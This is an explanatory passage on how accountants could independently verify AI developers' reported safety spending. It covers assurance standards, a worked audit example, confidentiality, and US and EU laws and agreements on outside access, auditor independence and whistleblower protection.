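Confirming the figure requires a separate engagement, usually with an accounting firm. *Assurance* is an independent practitioner's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, on whether a reported figure meets stated criteria. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes the main international standards. ISAE 3000 covers limited or reasonable assurance on most things other than financial accounts, and ISRS 4400 covers agreed-upon procedures, which provide no assurance.

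| Engagement | What the practitioner does | What the report can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out a list of checks that the client has accepted | Findings only, such as "318 of the 320 names matched the payroll" |
| Limited assurance | Asks questions, compares figures and tests some records, mainly where errors seem likely | Nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest a material error |
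| Reasonable assurance | Studies the company's controls and tests enough records to make a material error unlikely | In the practitioner's opinion, the figure is correct in all material respects under the stated definition |

Agreed-upon procedures suit an investor who helped choose the procedures and can interpret a finding such as two names missing from a list. They can mislead everyone else, because a company can truthfully announce that accountants checked its safety spending when the accountants only compared two lists. Assurance requires the practitioner to be independent of the company. ISRS 4400, the standard for agreed-upon procedures, doesn't itself require this, though other rules or the contract may.

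Limited assurance covers a wide range of effort. One practitioner might spend a week on interviews and another might test hundreds of records, and both could publish the same conclusion. Readers should therefore look at the description of the work as well.

Other standards may apply, depending on how the company presents the figure. An auditor could examine a purely financial schedule as a single item under ISA 805, which also provides reasonable assurance. If the company put the figure in a sustainability report, the practitioner might use ISSA 5000, a newer standard for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

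Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can accept an assurance engagement only if the criteria are clear enough for different practitioners to reach similar answers. "Work that makes AI safe" would be too vague, but a schedule of named projects, with rules for allocating shared staff and computing, could be clear enough. A careful practitioner might give reasonable assurance on the cost of the listed projects but decline to give an opinion on whether they all count as safety research.

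### An engagement at the example company

Suppose the example company reports that it spent the $600 million it had planned for safety: $240 million on 320 staff, $200 million on computing and $160 million on outside payments. It hires a practitioner to give reasonable assurance, and the practitioner treats errors totaling more than $30 million, or 5 percent of the reported spending, as material. The work has seven steps.

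| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the definition before the year begins | Managers choosing the most flattering definition once they know the costs | A definition that was too generous from the start |
| Reconcile the safety ledger to the audited accounts | Invented costs, costs from another year and costs counted twice | Product work entered as safety, which leaves the total unchanged |
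| Sample payroll and contracts | Staff who left, and payments for something other than the stated work | People whose jobs changed but whose titles didn't |
| Match computing logs to projects | Hours nobody used, wrong prices and jobs with no approved project | Product experiments run under a safety project's code |
| Interview staff | Safety teams that drifted into product work | Anything staff are afraid to mention |
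| Restate last year under this year's definition | Growth that comes from relabelling | Relabelling in years before the comparison begins |
| Publish the result | A company quoting only the flattering parts of a private report | Readers who see only the headline figure |

For the reconciliation, the practitioner puts every dollar of research expense into one of two columns. Safety has $600 million and everything else has $9.4 billion, and together they must equal the $10 billion in the audited accounts. A company that wanted to add a false $50 million to the safety column would have to take it out of the other column, where a named team's recorded expense would then be less than its payroll.

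Sampling works well for errors that affect many people. Suppose 16 of the 320 safety staff, or 5 percent, really spent the year on products. If the practitioner picks 60 people at random, the chance that none of the 16 is among them is

(260 ÷ 320) × (259 ÷ 319) × … × (245 ÷ 305) ≈ 3 percent

so the sample has a 97 percent chance of including at least one. If only three people are on the wrong list, the chance falls to about 46 percent, but their combined cost is just $2.25 million. The calculation also assumes that the practitioner recognises product work when she sees it, which is much harder than drawing the sample.

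If she finds three people in the sample who spent the year on products, she applies that 5 percent rate to the whole group and gets 16 people and $12 million, which is below the $30 million limit. But if she also finds $20 million of errors in the computing line, the total is $32 million, and the company has to correct its figure or accept a report that includes her objection.

To check outside payments, she can write to the recipients of the largest contracts and ask what they were paid and what they did for it. She should send the letters herself, because a company that invented a payment could also invent the reply.

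The 80 million chip-hours behind the computing line equal about 9,100 chips running nonstop for a year. The practitioner can ask which chips these were and check the price of $2.50 an hour against suppliers' invoices. She then picks individual jobs from the logs and asks for each job's proposal, written before it ran, and whatever the job produced. A job with neither may still have been safety research, but the company would have trouble proving it.

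Interviews are most useful if the practitioner chooses whom to interview and no manager is in the room. "What were you working on in March?" is a better question than "Do you do safety research?", because most people on a safety team will sincerely say yes to the second. She should also ask the heads of product teams whether they borrowed anyone from the safety team.

This year's figure is more likely to be too high, so the practitioner starts with entries in the safety ledger and looks for evidence behind them. To check for relabelling, she works in the opposite direction, starting with last year's payroll and computing logs and looking for safety work that the ledger left out. Last year's figure is more likely to be too low, because a low starting point makes growth look faster and could also reduce the baseline for a spending floor. Suppose the company reported $500 million last year and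 $600 million this year, an increase of 20 percent. If she finds another $70 million from last year that would have counted under this year's definition, the comparable figure is $570 million and the real growth is about 5 percent.

The published report should include the definition of safety spending, the amount on each line, the restated figure for last year and the errors the company declined to correct. If the company is allowed to publish only the conclusion, the report will cost almost as much but be much less useful to the public.

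### Keeping details private

Accountants routinely read payrolls, contracts and plans for unreleased products, so secrecy is a weak reason for a developer to refuse to have its spending checked. The accountant can work on the company's premises and use employee numbers and project codes instead of names. The public needs only the totals, and most of the sensitive material is in the underlying records.

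Some totals reveal secrets when published together. If the example company publishes both $200 million of safety computing and 80 million chip-hours, anyone can divide one by the other and learn that it pays $2.50 per chip-hour, a price its suppliers may have required it to keep confidential. It could instead publish the hours as a share of all research computing, here 3.3 percent, and have the practitioner confirm the calculation.

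The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shows how far such protection can go. It requires safety audits of large AI developers, but lets a developer restrict the auditor's note-taking and require her to read documents on site without removing them. The developer can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. A ban on notes would be hard to reconcile with assurance standards, which require a practitioner to record enough for another experienced practitioner to follow her work. The developer and auditor could agree to keep her notes in a locked room at the company, provided the company can't read or alter them.

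### Access for investors and embedded evaluators

An investor who negotiates before buying can get all of this by contract, including the right to choose the practitioner and receive the report directly. But once a company lists its shares, US fair disclosure rules generally stop it from giving important information to favoured investors unless it tells everyone else or those investors agree to keep it confidential. Someone who holds such information normally can't trade on it, so a large fund might prefer not to see the ledger.

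Ordinary shareholders have a narrower right. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can inspect a company's books for a proper purpose. Since the state amended the law in 2025, this right has mostly covered formal records such as board minutes and papers prepared for directors. A shareholder might therefore obtain a safety budget that went to the board, but probably not the payroll and logs needed to check it.

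Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which Delaware requires to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public purpose. The law lets a company's charter require an outsider to certify that report. A developer could use this to commit itself to publishing an independently checked figure for its safety spending, and would then have to amend its charter to stop.

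*Embedded evaluators* are outside specialists who work inside a developer for long periods, with access to its models and staff. They could notice a safety team moving to product work as it happened, while an accountant arriving months later would have to reconstruct the move from records. But their job is to judge models and safeguards, so their contracts may give them no right to see salaries or invoices. They also depend on the company's goodwill for access, and might hesitate to risk it by disputing how spending was classified.

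Evaluators and accountants could do more together. The practitioner could select 200 safety jobs from the example company's computing logs, mix them with 200 product jobs, and remove the labels. An evaluator would then classify all 400 from their proposals and code. If she disagreed with the company about safety jobs that used 15 percent of the sampled hours, and the practitioner applied that rate to the whole $200 million, the disputed amount would be $30 million, which would use up the entire allowance for error.

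### Laws and agreements on outside access

Governments have started to require or encourage outside checks on AI developers, but mostly on their safety practices, not on what they spend.

| Law or agreement | Does it reach spending? | Does it bind? | When does it start? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | No figure or minimum, though the non-profit can demand resources | Yes, with disputes going to a San Francisco court | October 2025 |
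| White House accord | No, only controls on models | No | Signed September 2026, with outside auditors due by the end of the year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if the company puts spending into its safety framework or public claims | Yes, with fines | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, it concerns auditors | Yes, for the auditors it covers | Became law in September 2026, and new California laws normally take effect the following January |
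| EU code of practice | Partly, because managers must oversee resources | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI mainly covers who makes safety decisions. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, and its chair receives any information about AI safety that goes to the company's board. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations. The office could ask for a safety budget at one of those meetings. But the state can hire experts at the non-profit's expense only to review certain major changes, such as a change of control or moving the headquarters out of California, so the state would have to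 pay for an annual check of spending itself.

A less noticed clause may be more useful because it requires the company to give the non-profit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the non-profit's board decides. That board could ask for a full safety ledger and for accountants to test it. However, largely the same people would make and receive the request. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed much of the restructuring, reported in September that the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two such directors.

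Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the non-profit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It recommends that OpenAI's first yearly progress report, due around the end of October 2026, state how much money and how many people support the safety committee. Those numbers would help, but they would show only the cost of oversight, which could be a few million dollars at a company spending hundreds of millions on safety research.

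The White House accord of September 2026 calls for more outside checking but leaves most of the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that tests the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in December to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These audits won't necessarily verify safety spending, since an auditor can test whether a model can break into outside systems without seeing the payroll.

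The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Another firm, Arnold & Porter, argues in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If yearly outside audits of safety controls become normal, a developer may find it harder to explain why nobody has checked its spending.

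Illinois went further and became the first state to require audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audits and for the safety frameworks that developers must publish. Each year an independent auditor will report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on those frameworks. The subjects listed for the frameworks include testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, but not spending.

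A developer could still choose to bring its safety spending under the law, which requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If the example company wrote a safety spending floor into its framework, the yearly auditor would have grounds to ask for the ledger, and the attorney general could seek a fine if the company missed the floor. The fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million, which is small beside a shortfall of $100 million. The company could also remove the floor by publishing a changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

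The Illinois General Assembly also banned developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that advertised spending $600 million on preventing catastrophes, knowing the true figure was $200 million, might well break this rule. Only the state attorney general can bring a case, so a misled donor couldn't sue under it.

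California's AB 1405, whose title refers to the registration of AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version, which would have enrolled auditors with a state agency and set minimum standards for the AI audits that other state laws require. A public register could help a developer or investor find a qualified auditor, but it wouldn't give that auditor the right to see anyone's accounts.

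Of these measures, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says the most about money. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit their management to overseeing whether the people responsible for managing the most serious risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing. The code sets no minimum and doesn't require developers to publish the amounts. But the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. An official who doubted a developer's claim of adequate resources could ask for the relevant budget, though the public might never see it.

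Investigators in the United States can also compel disclosure in particular cases. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to require testimony and documents from executives. Such a request could cover safety budgets if a company had cited them to win customers. But an investigation happens once, after something has gone wrong, so it can't replace a yearly check.

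### Independence and the shortage of experts

The accord doesn't define who may act as an outside auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. One company could meet the commitment with a thorough investigation and another with a short report from a friendly consultant.

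Illinois is stricter. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest among the people involved and how it manages them. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid disputes, even if its fee doesn't depend on its findings. An investor or a trustee could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

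A firm also shouldn't check its own work. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it is reviewing. The equivalent here would be a consultant who built the safety ledger, decided which projects belonged in it, and then gave assurance on the total.

Expertise may be harder to find than formal independence. An accountant can confirm that a researcher exists, earns $750,000 and used 200,000 chip-hours. But many of the people who could judge whether her experiment was safety research or product work are employed by a developer, hold shares in one from a past job, or hope to be hired by one.

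Independent safety organisations have conflicts of interest too. Many will probably receive money from the shares that Anthropic employees have pledged to charity, so a researcher at one of them could be judging a company whose share price affects her employer's funding. It isn't clear that the Illinois ban on financial interests would cover a donation from a developer's employees.

The shortage matters less if specialists look only at the difficult cases. Illinois's safety audit law similarly lets an audit firm qualify by employing or contracting with people who have the technical knowledge. At the example company, accountants could settle most of the $600 million from records and send perhaps $60 million of disputed projects to a small panel. The panel could include academics and retired researchers, publish its members' financial ties, and decide without knowing how the company had classified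 each project. Its members would still disagree sometimes, so the report could show the total with and without the projects they disagreed on.

### Staff who report false figures

A payroll accountant or research manager would probably learn of a false safety spending figure before any outsider. SB 315 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher may qualify, but an accountant who notices that $200 million of product training has been reclassified as safety spending probably doesn't.

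LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which covers a wider range of employees, to protect good-faith reports of violations. The report would still have to concern a violation of SB 315. Relabelling costs in an internal ledger isn't a violation by itself, but publishing the relabelled figures as evidence of how the company manages catastrophic risk could be.

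Federal law offers better protection at listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects their employees when they report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, whether to a supervisor or a federal agency. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public. The SEC can also pay informants between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Staff at a private developer such as OpenAI can also report to the SEC, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have done so, which excludes an employee who told only her manager.

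An employee who relies on any of these laws takes a considerable risk and has to guess whether a misclassified project amounts to fraud. An interview in an assurance engagement is much easier for her. If the practitioner speaks privately to 40 people chosen from the payroll and reports only totals, one of them can mention that her team spent the autumn on a product launch, and her manager won't know who said it.
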